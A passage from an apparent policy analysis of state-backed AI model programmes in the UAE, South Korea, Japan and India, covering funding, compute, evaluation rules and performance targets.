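Other countries can download a strong Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 instead of building one. The UAE may find it harder to use Chinese models in its ministries because of its promises to the United States, which would make a domestic model worth more to the UAE than to a government that has made no such promises.

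### Retreat or division of labour

The Technology Innovation Institute has lowered its target. In 2023 it compared Falcon with GPT-4. In October 2026 its chief researcher, Hakim Hacid, said it was concentrating on specialised skills in language, speech and documents, where Arabic AI still has a lot of room to grow. The laboratory could be retreating because it couldn't keep up, but the change could also be sensible. If the country can get the best general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, its own researchers should work on subjects those companies are likely to neglect, such as Emirati poetry.

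The dates don't fit the second explanation well. Falcon had already shrunk to 11 billion weights by May 2024, a year before the agreement on chips and the campus. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, but Falcon 2 must have been nearly finished by then. The institute seems to have stopped trying to build larger models before anyone had secured access to foreign ones, probably because its 180-billion-weight model had stayed near the top so briefly.

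Faisal Al Bannai, the presidential adviser who oversees the institute's parent council, said that having these capabilities in the UAE gives the country real freedom to set its own priorities. This argument for building at home would apply whatever foreign companies offer. Officials also do not defend small models by pointing to the American ones.

K2 Horizon is the strongest evidence that the country has not retreated from building large general models. If access to foreign models had made large domestic ones unnecessary, the state would hardly have paid for this 375-billion-weight model sixteen months after the campus deal. Work on large general models instead moved from one state laboratory to another. The two may divide the work between them, though untidily, since both now make Arabic models and nobody has published a plan that assigns the work.

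The amount of computation used in the UAE's largest training runs has hardly changed since 2023. Falcon-180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train that year, and the most demanding K2 Horizon model took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ three years later. The leading American companies increased their spending many times over in that period. Abu Dhabi did too, but it put most of the new money into those companies' shares and data centres.

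## South Korea: a government competition to choose the national model

South Korea's government made companies compete to build the national model and set them a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Abu Dhabi pays its own laboratories to build models, so it never has to choose between companies. The Korean case tests whether a competition picks the right developer, and whether a performance target is useful when the leading models keep improving.

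### Five teams and a shrinking field

The science ministry launched the project in June 2025, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry chose five teams, each led by one company. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud belong to large groups, and Naver runs the country's best-known search engine. NC AI came out of a video game company, and Upstage was a start-up. The ministry planned to drop teams in successive rounds until two remained, and it lent chips to the teams still competing and helped them get training data.

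Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*, puts the chip support at about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second. 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* that a ministry official valued 1,000 chips for six months at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team. That is nearly $7 per chip-hour, more than twice the highest price that Denain and Wu assume for a somewhat weaker chip, so the sum in won makes the support look more generous than it is.

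Six months on 1,000 chips comes to about 4.4 million chip-hours. Mistral used about 5.8 million for the run that produced Large 4, so a Korean team would need all of the state's chips for almost eight months to repeat that run, leaving none for experiments. SK Telecom and LG can add their own computing power, but Upstage probably depends more on the state.

The contest concentrated the chips in fewer teams without adding many. If all four teams in the second round had 768 chips each, the ministry was lending about 3,070 in total. Three teams with 1,000 each use 3,000.

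### What "built from scratch" means

The ministry wanted models built from scratch, and the main argument in the first round was over what "from scratch" meant. In early January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, another start-up, accused Upstage of deriving its model from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model by Z.ai. Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints to outside engineers, and the accuser apologised.

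Training logs can settle a dispute like this because they record the model's loss, the usual measure of prediction error, from the start of training. A network with random weights initially assigns about equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its loss starts near the natural logarithm of the vocabulary's size, which is about 12.2 for 200,000 tokens. A model that started from someone else's trained weights could already predict text, so its loss would start at perhaps 2 or 3.

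Naver Cloud's model could process images using an encoder, a component that turns an image into numbers for the language model. The encoder used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver replied that it had built the language model itself and that using a proven encoder was an ordinary engineering choice. In mid-January the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the originality requirement, although its score would have kept it in the contest. The ministry also eliminated NC AI because of its low score.

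In effect, the ministry let teams use published designs and open-source code, as every developer does, but required them to start with random weights and do the training themselves. The best argument for this rule is that a team that has trained everything once can do it again without help. But Alibaba couldn't take back an encoder that Naver had already downloaded, and an encoder is small next to the language model it serves. The rule eliminated Naver, which had been training Korean language models since 2021, over a skill it could probably have acquired fairly cheaply.

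The rule also did not cover training data, so a team could apparently start from random weights, train on text that a foreign model had written, and still pass. MBZUAI's institute in Abu Dhabi did something similar when it used Chinese models to write examples for the last stage of K2 Horizon's training.

The ministry held an extra selection to fill the empty place, and Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research staff, joined the contest in February. The other three teams had submitted their second-round models by mid-July, while Motif had until the end of the month, according to 서 (2026, *독파모 2차전 앞두고 막판 분주…'산업 활용성'에 총력*).

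### The second evaluation

The ministry announced the results on 18 August 2026. It published the averages and the gap between the first and fourth teams in each part, but not the individual teams' scores.

| Part | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert assessment | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User assessment | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

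Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 15 from tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body. No team scored more than 30. A different team came first in each part.

The maximum marks are a poor guide to how much each part mattered, because a part in which every team scores nearly the same has little effect on the ranking. The experts could award up to 35 points, but the teams' scores from them differed by at most 2.4, compared with 5.0 for the users, who could award up to 25. The user evaluation therefore had the most room to decide who was eliminated, despite having the smallest maximum.

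LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage went through, and Motif didn't.

### Why the ministry dropped Motif

Motif 3 scored highest of the four teams' models on the international Intelligence Index, with 47 points, and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored lowest, with about 31. The ministry eliminated the Motif 3 team and kept LG's.

The second vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that Motif had done less well on "usability and applicability". The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. It credited SK Telecom with strong performance in mathematics and Korean, and with large commercial deployments. Upstage gained from its work with the Daum web portal and with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer.

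The ministry hasn't said how it converted index scores into marks, but a rough calculation shows how Motif could have lost. If each index point was worth a quarter of a mark, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth 4.0 marks, which happens to equal the published gap. Ignoring the NIA tests, Motif would then have had to lose more than 4.0 marks to LG in the other two parts to finish behind LG. It could lose at most 2.4 with the experts, so it would have had to lose more than 1.6 with the users.

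The ministry drew 200 members of the public at random from about 1,400 applicants, and 185 of them scored the models, for 10 of the 25 user marks. Ryu said their scores did not affect who was eliminated. Motif must therefore have lost its place because of the scores from the experts and the professional users. Ryu refused to give more detail, saying it could harm the company.

Some people suspected that Motif's score came from "benchmaxing", or tuning a model to well-known tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. The judges did not take the issue into account in their marks.

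The decision makes sense if the government wanted a model that Koreans would use. A phone company and a partner of a web portal can put a model in front of millions of people, which a small research company can't. But judging entrants on likely use favours companies that already have customers, and it has little to do with the ministry's other aim of matching 95 percent of the leading models' performance. Motif was the best entrant on performance and apparently the weakest on likely use.

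*독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) collects academics' proposals for changing the third round. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University argued that the judges should measure usability with reproducible figures, such as response time, running cost and how well a model works with other software. He also wanted to use a foreign index only as a pass mark or give it a weight of 20 to 30 percent, because otherwise companies would spend the national budget on climbing a foreign leaderboard. The index already counted for 25 percent in August, so this limit wouldn't have saved Motif. Firm usability measures might have, or might at least have made the result easier to accept.

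Park Seung-hee of the company Nara Knowledge Information pointed out that users react to the interface and tools around a model as well as to the model itself. This matters to Motif's case because a company with a polished app can score well with a weaker model.

### Ninety-five percent of what?

Whether a model meets the 95 percent target can depend on the choice of index and date. The table uses scores from earlier in this report and includes Mistral's Medium 3.5 because it has results on two indices.

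| Model | Compared with | Index | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 (47) | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 (61) | Intelligence Index 4.1 | 77 percent |
| Motif 3 (47) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 (51) | Intelligence Index 4.1 | 92 percent |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (142.5) | GPT-5, August 2025 (150) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 95 percent |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (142.5) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 88 percent |
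| Mistral Medium 3.5 (5) | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 (26) | Intelligence Index 5.0.1 | 19 percent |

Motif 3's relative score rises from 77 to 92 percent if it is compared with a model from four months earlier. Mistral's Medium 3.5 was sixteen months behind the frontier when it came out, but it exactly meets a 95 percent target if the government uses the Epoch index and measures against GPT-5. On the current Intelligence Index, it scores less than a fifth as high as Mistral's next model, which does not lead the index.

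The Epoch percentages also depend on the scale's arbitrary zero. If every score were 100 points lower, Medium 3.5 would score 42.5 and GPT-5 would score 50, so Medium 3.5 would be at 85 percent of GPT-5's score.

A target in months would avoid most of these problems. For example, the ministry could have asked for a model that reached its score on a specified version of an index no more than four months after the first model to do so. That would have been about as demanding as the 95 percent target was in mid-2026, judging by China's Kimi K3, which met both standards when it came out in July.

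### A second, much larger programme

By the August results, the government was losing confidence in the contest. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that month that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". In late September the press reported that the ministry was considering whether to hold the last round. Bae answered on Facebook that the contest would continue and that Korea had to pursue frontier AI as well. The ministry now expects to name the two finalists in February 2027, instead of by the end of 2026 as originally planned.

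Officials say that the preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 changed their view of the race. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of the National Assembly, wasn't persuaded, writing that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the government designed the contest and that "what was lacking was our strategy." He has a point, since anyone who sets a target relative to the leaders has to expect them to improve.

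The ministry's answer is a separate frontier programme, due to start in March 2027. It differs from the contest in size and in method. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, breaks down the September budget proposal:

| Item | Amount (won) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin class | 3.85 trillion |
| About 1 trillion tokens of high-quality training data | 0.8 trillion |
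| Programme for generative AI researchers | 0.025 trillion |

These total about 4.7 trillion won, or $3.5 billion, almost 40 times the 120 billion won of chips in the contest's third round. The chip budget is about $285,000 per chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and perhaps running costs. The data would cost about 60 US cents per thousand tokens, far more than ordinary web text, which suggests that experts would write or check it.

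The state will take shares instead of giving grants so that the public can benefit from any returns, and private investors must match its money (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Officials may set up a special company to hold the investment. Because the money is equity, the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the deal first.

At first the ministry meant to give the work to the contest's two finalists. Bae told the National Assembly in October that it changed its mind because each contestant had received about 1,000 chips, and giving 10,000 or more to the same companies would have looked like favouritism. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry therefore chose an open call and equity. The finalists will be able to join the frontier programme or adapt their models for particular industries, and the ministry is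 considering giving them some advantage in the selection. Other companies, including start-ups, can also apply, so Motif could still return.

Ryu gave the reasons for the new method at a briefing on 2 October. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) quotes him as saying that the ministry had asked companies and experts whether they could catch up if it kept dividing chips among competitors, and that they agreed it should concentrate the chips instead. The arithmetic is consistent with their advice, since one team with 3,000 chips would have about 13 million chip-hours in six months, more than twice what Large 4 took. But the companies that gave this advice are also the most likely to receive the larger sum, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

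Ryu acknowledged that the contest also left the eliminated companies with a stigma. He said the ministry had foreseen this but saw no other way to stretch limited resources.

### A lower target

Ryu called it unrealistic to try to compete with American companies as equals. He thought Korea could aim for models close to the best Chinese ones if private investors matched the state's roughly 5 trillion won. The government's target has changed under this report's test, which requires two dated government statements. In June 2025 the government wanted 95 percent of the leading global models' performance, and in October 2026 it wanted to come near the top Chinese models.

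The change to the target is smaller than it looks, because Kimi K3 had briefly met the old one in July. The new wording mostly makes explicit what the old target meant in practice. The larger retreat is in the purpose of the contest, which began as a search for Korea's most capable model and will now shift its focus to models for particular industries.

The funding makes the new target plausible but doesn't guarantee it. The programme's budget is about sixteen times what Z.ai spent on research compute, but Kimi K3 is stronger than Z.ai's models, and Chinese spending is rising too. The budget is small next to American spending. It would cover about a month of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the expected private investment at 11 trillion won, which would bring the total to about $12 billion, enough for about three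 and a half months of Anthropic's spending at that rate.

### Do the two programmes duplicate each other?

Critics think the government should choose between the contest and the new frontier model programme. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public agencies to prefer the frontier model as soon as one exists and wonders whether the government would then be continuing the contest only to comply with its own policy. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University objects that the contest was itself meant to produce a frontier model. He wants the government to define what the new programme should achieve, consider upgrading existing models, and avoid paying twice for data.

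Bae replies that the programmes serve different needs. The frontier model is for dealing with cybersecurity threats and unsolved problems, while most industries need models that are cheap, fast, secure and specialised. The ministry adds that it will link the programmes so that the larger effort can use the people and technology from the contest.

Bae is right that a factory seldom needs the largest model. But in his reply he doesn't explain why smaller models should come from a separate contest. Developers often make small models by training them on a larger model's outputs, so a successful frontier programme could supply small models too. The contest's models are also large and general. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has a third more weights than A.X K1, and LG's co-head of research, Lim Woo-hyung, said in August that the company had to scale its model up because small ones couldn't close the gap with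 the global leaders.

The chips needed for the duplication would cost little. The ministry has promised each finalist about 1,000 chips throughout 2027, worth about 160 billion won for both at August's rental value, or a little over 3 percent of the frontier budget. Engineers are scarcer, so if both finalists join the frontier programme, the industrial track will lose its strongest teams, but if neither does, the frontier programme will lack the people the state has just spent two years supporting.

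A better argument for continuing the contest for now is that the frontier programme has no developer yet and could fail to attract enough private money. Cancelling the contest in late 2026 would also have broken the government's promise to three companies and made others more careful about entering the next one.

### The budget vote and what remains open

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and researchers to develop a top-tier Korean model, according to *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026). The items in September's proposal add up to 4.675 trillion won, but the difference is probably due to rounding, because the total AI budget hasn't changed since then.

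Lawmakers approved the money without knowing who would receive it. Bae had told them in October that he had proposed the programme, that it was still at the idea stage, and that officials hadn't written up the minutes of some meetings, as 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*. The ministry had promised to open the call for applicants as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipient around February, but it doesn't appear to have opened the call by 5 December. In October it also hadn't decided whether to allow foreign investment, which matters a good deal because the programme's purpose is national control.

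Reactions to the vote focused on demand. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants public agencies to buy Korean AI services instead of building their own chatbots, so that start-ups can show other customers a record of sales. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) also quotes Park Ji-hwan, head of the company ThinkforBL, who warns against concentrating the budget on a few recipients. The government has already started buying one Korean AI service. In August it chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to offer the whole population a chatbot built on Korean models, and it budgeted 250 billion won for the service in 2027. That is more than twice the value of the chips it is lending the three remaining contestants in the second half of 2026.

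## Japan: a subsidised consortium that chose robots and factories

South Korea was behind the leaders, and its government responded by budgeting billions of dollars for another general model. Japan's government is also spending much more than it used to, but it wants a model that can control robots and run factories. In June 2026 the industry ministry chose Noetra, a new company led by the telecoms operator SoftBank, to receive up to 1 trillion yen over five years, or about $6.2 billion (Chen 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). The Japanese case tests whether a country well behind in language models gets more for its money by aiming at a different kind of AI.

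### Small grants for many language models

Japan began by spreading compute across many developers. In February 2024 the ministry started GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge. NEDO, the state agency that manages it, helps developers pay for chips and brings them together to share what they learn. NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, its March 2026 plan for the Noetra project, describes GENIAC's purpose as building up Japan's ability to develop generative AI as fast as possible. GENIAC could achieve that without producing a leading model. The first awards totalled less than 10 billion yen, about a fortieth of what Noetra is getting in its first year.

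One recipient was LLM-jp, an open research group coordinated by the National Institute of Informatics. In December 2024 it published a 172-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, and the training data. In the group's own tests the model beat GPT-3.5 in Japanese. This was a low bar, since OpenAI had put GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT two years earlier.

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that also works on robots and chips, used GENIAC compute to train PLaMo-100B, a model with 100 billion weights. Its developers reported in 2024 that it performed about as well as GPT-4 on Japanese tasks. The company later sold versions for finance and translation, according to Sacra's *Sakana Evolutionary Model Merge Advantage*. None of these results comes from an independent index.

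SoftBank built a much larger model, Sarashina, with 460 billion weights. In November 2025 it announced that it would sell businesses access to Sarashina mini, a lightweight model based on what the company had learned (SoftBank, 2025). SK Telecom's A.X K1 is only slightly larger than Sarashina, so Japan's problem wasn't that its companies couldn't train big models.

### Sakana AI's change of mind

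Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up founded in 2023, tried to avoid the expense of training a large model by combining models that others had already trained. Its co-founder David Ha told the news agency AFP in 2025 that a new company building a gigantic model had little chance of success, "especially in Japan", as SpaceDaily reported. Sakana's software mixes several open models in many ways, tests each mixture on a benchmark, and uses the best ones as the starting point for the next round. One result was a Japanese model with 7 billion weights.

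The company later built Fugu, a model that directs a pool of other models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* rates Fugu's strongest version as level with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, and advertises this as frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Sakana took the rival models' scores from their developers, which makes the comparison less reliable. Fugu is also exposed to any foreign controls on the models in its pool. If some of those are American models sold over the internet, Washington could still restrict them.

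Sakana's newest release, Namazu Small (November 2026), is also built on an American model. Sakana made it by further training Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Nano, and it has 30 billion weights. Its average score on a set of tests was higher than that of an Nvidia model four times its size, according to 日本時事新聞's *サカナAI、300億パラメータの「Namazu Small」 4倍規模のNVIDIAモデルも試験平均で上回る* (2026).

But Sakana has decided to train its own model from scratch. EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) reports that Sakana planned to begin pre-training Sawara Small in December 2026 and publish the weights in spring 2027, with a larger model to follow. The company wants control over the training data and methods, which it can't get by merging other people's models. It had also raised $200 million, so it could afford to train one.

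| Developer | Model | Weights (billion) | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp | LLM-jp-3 172B | 172 | Not among Noetra's listed participants |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo-100B | 100 | Lent its PLaMo engineers to Noetra |
| SoftBank | Sarashina | 460 | Leads Noetra |
| Sakana AI | Namazu Small | 30 | Invested in Noetra and is training its own model |

### One company instead of many

Noetra's core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, and 44 companies and organisations have invested. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* reports that the ministry will provide about 390 billion yen (387.3 billion yen, or $2.4 billion, before rounding) in the 2026 fiscal year, which ends in March 2027. Later payments depend on progress.

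Japan put rival developers into one company, whereas South Korea let rival teams compete and eliminated them one by one. In its call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), NEDO refused bids for only part of the work, so a small developer could hardly have bid alone. It also judged bidders on whether they could bring in good engineers from other organisations.

Noetra's staff come mainly from its shareholders and from AIST, a state research institute that does the project's exploratory research. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, spent years building language models at SoftBank. Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026) announced that the company's chief executive, Daisuke Okanohara, would lead model development and that the head of the PLaMo team would join him. GENIAC had paid for those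 engineers to learn how to train models while they worked at separate companies, so it helped prepare for Noetra, whatever GENIAC's own models achieved.

Funding a single consortium avoids paying several teams to repeat the same experiments, but it leaves the ministry with nobody to compare Noetra with. South Korea learned from its contest that a small start-up could outscore LG on an international index. Japan's approach gives up that kind of information, though Sakana's Sawara may supply some of it, since Sakana will train a Japanese model independently.

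The ministry's money will mostly matter after 2028. Noetra plans to start building a data centre with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips in April 2027 and to begin operating it in June 2028. Until then it will use the machines of Japanese computing providers. In less than nine days, all 27,500 chips could provide as many chip-hours as Mistral used for Large 4, and Rubin chips are more powerful than Mistral's. The site will draw roughly 140 megawatts, according to *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026).

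The public money may not cover all of this. At the roughly $285,000 per chip that South Korea has budgeted, 27,500 chips would cost $7.8 billion, more than the $6.2 billion Japan has promised. Japan may be paying less per chip, but if not, Noetra's shareholders will have to contribute a lot. The company's launch announcement did not include a figure for their investment.

### The case for physical AI

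Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, for example by steering a car, moving a robot arm or adjusting a production line. Unlike a language model, a robot's model has to interpret camera images, sounds and sensor readings, then choose a movement. It also has to account for physics, such as how heavy an object is and whether it will slip.

The Japanese argument starts from data. Language models learn largely from the web, which is open to every laboratory, so the companies with the most chips have the advantage. But little factory data is on the web. Machine tool settings, the force a gripper applies and the corrections a skilled worker makes are in companies' own records, if they are recorded at all. Japan has many such companies, and Noetra's shareholders include the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries. Tamba presents Noetra as a "third option"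 besides American and Chinese AI, according to 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

Manufacturers also hesitate to give these records to a foreign AI provider because the records contain trade secrets. A domestic model would let manufacturers train on the data inside Japan. Junichi Miyakawa, SoftBank's chief executive, made this argument at the launch. SoftBank would benefit commercially, since it supplies AI infrastructure to Noetra.

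Japan's data advantage is probably smaller than its supporters suggest. American laboratories lack factories, but China has more of them than Japan and installs more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world combined. Japanese manufacturers would also have to share their data. Noetra's shareholders include three competing machine-tool makers, DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak, and none of them has an obvious reason to improve a model that the other two will use. The published list of major participants includes Honda but not Toyota or Nissan, though Toyota backs Preferred Networks.

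NEDO's goals suggest that real factory data won't be enough. By March 2029, it wants the model to generate synthetic data that companies can use to train smaller models. Such data is useful when real examples are scarce, but foreign developers can generate it too.

### Do robots need a frontier language model?

The most serious objection is that robot models may depend on the general models that Japan has stopped trying to match. For example, Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, began as a model trained on text and images from the web. Its developers then trained it on recordings of robot arms, with each movement written as a short string of tokens. The robot could follow instructions about objects that never appeared in the recordings, because the web training had covered them. If most of a robot's understanding comes from the general model, a better general model should make a better robot.

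The Japanese government accepts much of this. NEDO's plan warns that Japanese specialised models are built on foreign ones, so foreign companies' business decisions determine how much electricity Japanese AI uses. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* adds concerns about continued supply and the growing cost of imported digital services. Noetra's first model will therefore be a general one that reasons in text and understands Japanese, with images and video coming later. Japan is still competing in language models, but it has set itself an easier target.

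In a February 2026 briefing, the ministry and NEDO described that target as a model with the same basic performance as the open models that Japanese companies commonly use. If robots need the best general model, this one won't be good enough. If an ordinary open model will do, Noetra could download one for free, as Sakana did with Nemotron, and spend the money on robot data instead.

The government answers that foreign models may not stay available, and it has some recent evidence. On 30 June 2026, the day the ministry announced its choice, Anthropic said the US Commerce Department had lifted export controls on Claude Fable 5 and that it could offer the model again, News On Japan reported. A Japanese factory that relied on Fable 5 would have been without it until then. Open weights don't carry that risk once downloaded. The better argument for training from scratch is that developers may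 stop publishing weights, and Japan would then need people who know how to train a replacement.

Both sides could be partly right. A robot has to react within a fraction of a second, often using an onboard chip, so its model must be small. If developers train that model on a larger model's output, it will inherit the larger model's weaknesses. But a welding robot needs to know far less than a chatbot does, and good welding data may matter more than a few extra points on a general index. Noetra can't measure how much the larger model's quality and the specialised data each contribute until it has a model to test.

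### What would count as success

Noetra doesn't appear to have released a model by early December 2026, but it isn't late, because it promised its first for the fiscal year ending 31 March 2027. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026) reports that Noetra and AIST plan an improved version every year after that. Crypto News Australia's *Japanese Giants Unite to Build the Brain Behind the World’s Machines* says the founders were aiming for a trillion weights, about the size of Mistral Large 4, but Noetra didn't give a size in its launch announcement.

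| Deadline | What Noetra should deliver | A reasonable test of success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | A reasoning model that is good at Japanese | It matches the open models that Japanese companies already use, in tests Noetra doesn't run |
| March 2029 | A model that handles text, images, video and audio | Companies outside the consortium choose it over foreign open models |
| March 2031 | A model that also understands space and physical properties | Robots that use it do better than the same robots with a foreign model |

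The tests in the last column are stricter than the government's. NEDO expects to use standard benchmarks, but its plan sets no target score and leaves the choice of benchmarks to a yearly review because there are no settled tests for models that combine text, images and sound. The plan also suggests judging the wider benefits by how much companies use the models and what they say in interviews. Since 44 companies and organisations own part of Noetra, praise from them will be weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if Sakana, a shareholder with its own model, built its next product on Noetra's weights.

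Every year, outside experts will assess the latest model and decide whether to continue, change the goals or stop. This is a better safeguard than South Korea's fixed percentage if the reviewers are willing to use it. The first review is due in the 2026 fiscal year, before construction of the data centre starts, so they can stop the project while most of the 1 trillion yen is still unspent. Stopping later will be harder because Noetra will have a half-built data centre and 44 investors waiting for it to open.

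The government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026), and wants the robot industry to win more than 30 percent of the world market. Japanese companies could reach both targets by selling robots that run on American or Chinese models, so the targets don't measure Noetra's success.

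## India: public computing power for models in Indian languages

India has stayed with language models, whereas Japan changed the kind of AI it wanted to build. But India has aimed several of its models at languages that foreign companies have had less reason to master. The country has 22 officially recognised languages, written in 12 scripts, and hundreds of millions of people who would rather speak to a phone than type English into it. The Indian case tests whether a cheap model that works well in a country's own languages is a success even if it is far behind the frontier.

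### Cheap chips for many developers

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore (₹103.7 billion, or about $1.2 billion) over five years, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). That is roughly what Canada is putting into Cohere alone. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's senior civil servant, said when the ministry opened its compute portal that about 45 percent of the money is for computing (Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal*).

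Cloud companies bid to supply the chips, most of which the state doesn't own, and the government pays part of the bill for developers it approves. The original target was 10,000 chips, and by mid-2026 more than 38,000 were available at around ₹65 (about 75 US cents) an hour, as Business Standard (2026) reported. The government puts this at nearly a third of the average price worldwide. Some chips cost more, such as the AMD MI300X, which was ₹168 an hour in the winning bids that the Press Information Bureau published in 2025.

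The government has allotted developers far less computing time than the pool's 38,000 chips could supply. By August 2026 it had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The whole pool could deliver that in about ten days. Mistral used 5.8 million chip-hours to train Large 4, so the time approved for all 237 projects would cover only about 1.6 such runs, though the foundation-model teams may have a separate allotment.

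### What the state pays and what it gets

There are conflicting accounts of the subsidy. In 2025 a person familiar with the scheme told Outlook Business that the state would cover all the computing costs of foundation models and 40 percent of those for other work. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* put the support for model developers at up to 25 percent, through a mix of grants and equity. Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of Sarvam AI, the best-known of the supported companies, said in November that about 20 start-ups got a 40 percent discount. He is the most direct source, though he had an interest in making the subsidy sound modest.

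The state takes equity in exchange for compute, at least from Sarvam. The company gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must turn into shares. According to the Free Press Journal, citing the Economic Times, they were due to convert during Sarvam's $300 million funding round in 2026, leaving the state with 1 to 2 percent of the company. At the round's valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. South Korea lends each of its contestants chips worth about as much every six months.

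Such a small stake gives the government little control, and developers keep the intellectual property in their models, so the government's main leverage over them is that it can stop supplying cheap chips.

### Twenty winners and no eliminations

India opened its call for foundation models on 30 January 2025 and received 506 proposals in three phases, according to IndiaAI, the body that runs the Mission. The government initially asked for "state-of-the-art" models trained on Indian data and in line with global standards.

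The ministry selected Sarvam first, in April 2025, and then three more start-ups. It had 12 winners by February 2026 and 20 by August. South Korea's contest instead narrowed from five teams to three. Adding winners spares the ministry an argument like the one over Motif, but it leaves less money for each. Outlook Business put the fund for foundation models at ₹1,500 crore (about $170 million), which is less than $9 million per winner if split evenly among 20.

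| Developer | Main models | Weights (billion) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Sarvam 30B and 105B | 32 and 106 | Released, open weights |
| BharatGen | Param-1, Param2 | 2.9 (Param-1) | Released |
| Gnani.AI | Speech-to-speech model | 14 planned | Launched |
| Soket AI | Language model | 120 planned | A model launched in February |
| Chariot | Chariot-1 language and speech models | — | Launched in November |
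| Avataar AI | Video generation model | — | Launched |

BharatGen, the university-led consortium, is the only one of these that the state pays for outright. Its first model, Param-1, covered English and Hindi. The government says BharatGen will build models with trillions of weights, about a thousand times as many as Param-1, but it has not published a date for them.

Chariot is one of the first four winners, although the government announced no company of that name in 2025. It is probably the new name of Gan.ai, which Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reported was planning a 70-billion-parameter multilingual model with speech.

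### Sarvam starts again from scratch

Sarvam's early flagship, Sarvam-M, had about 24 billion weights. The company made it in 2025 by further training Mistral Small, a model from France's national champion. Critics in India objected that a company chosen to build a sovereign model had started from a foreign one, and Sarvam responded by training its next models itself. Critics also mocked how few people downloaded Sarvam-M in its first days, but this was a weaker criticism, since most business customers use a model through a company's own service and never download it.

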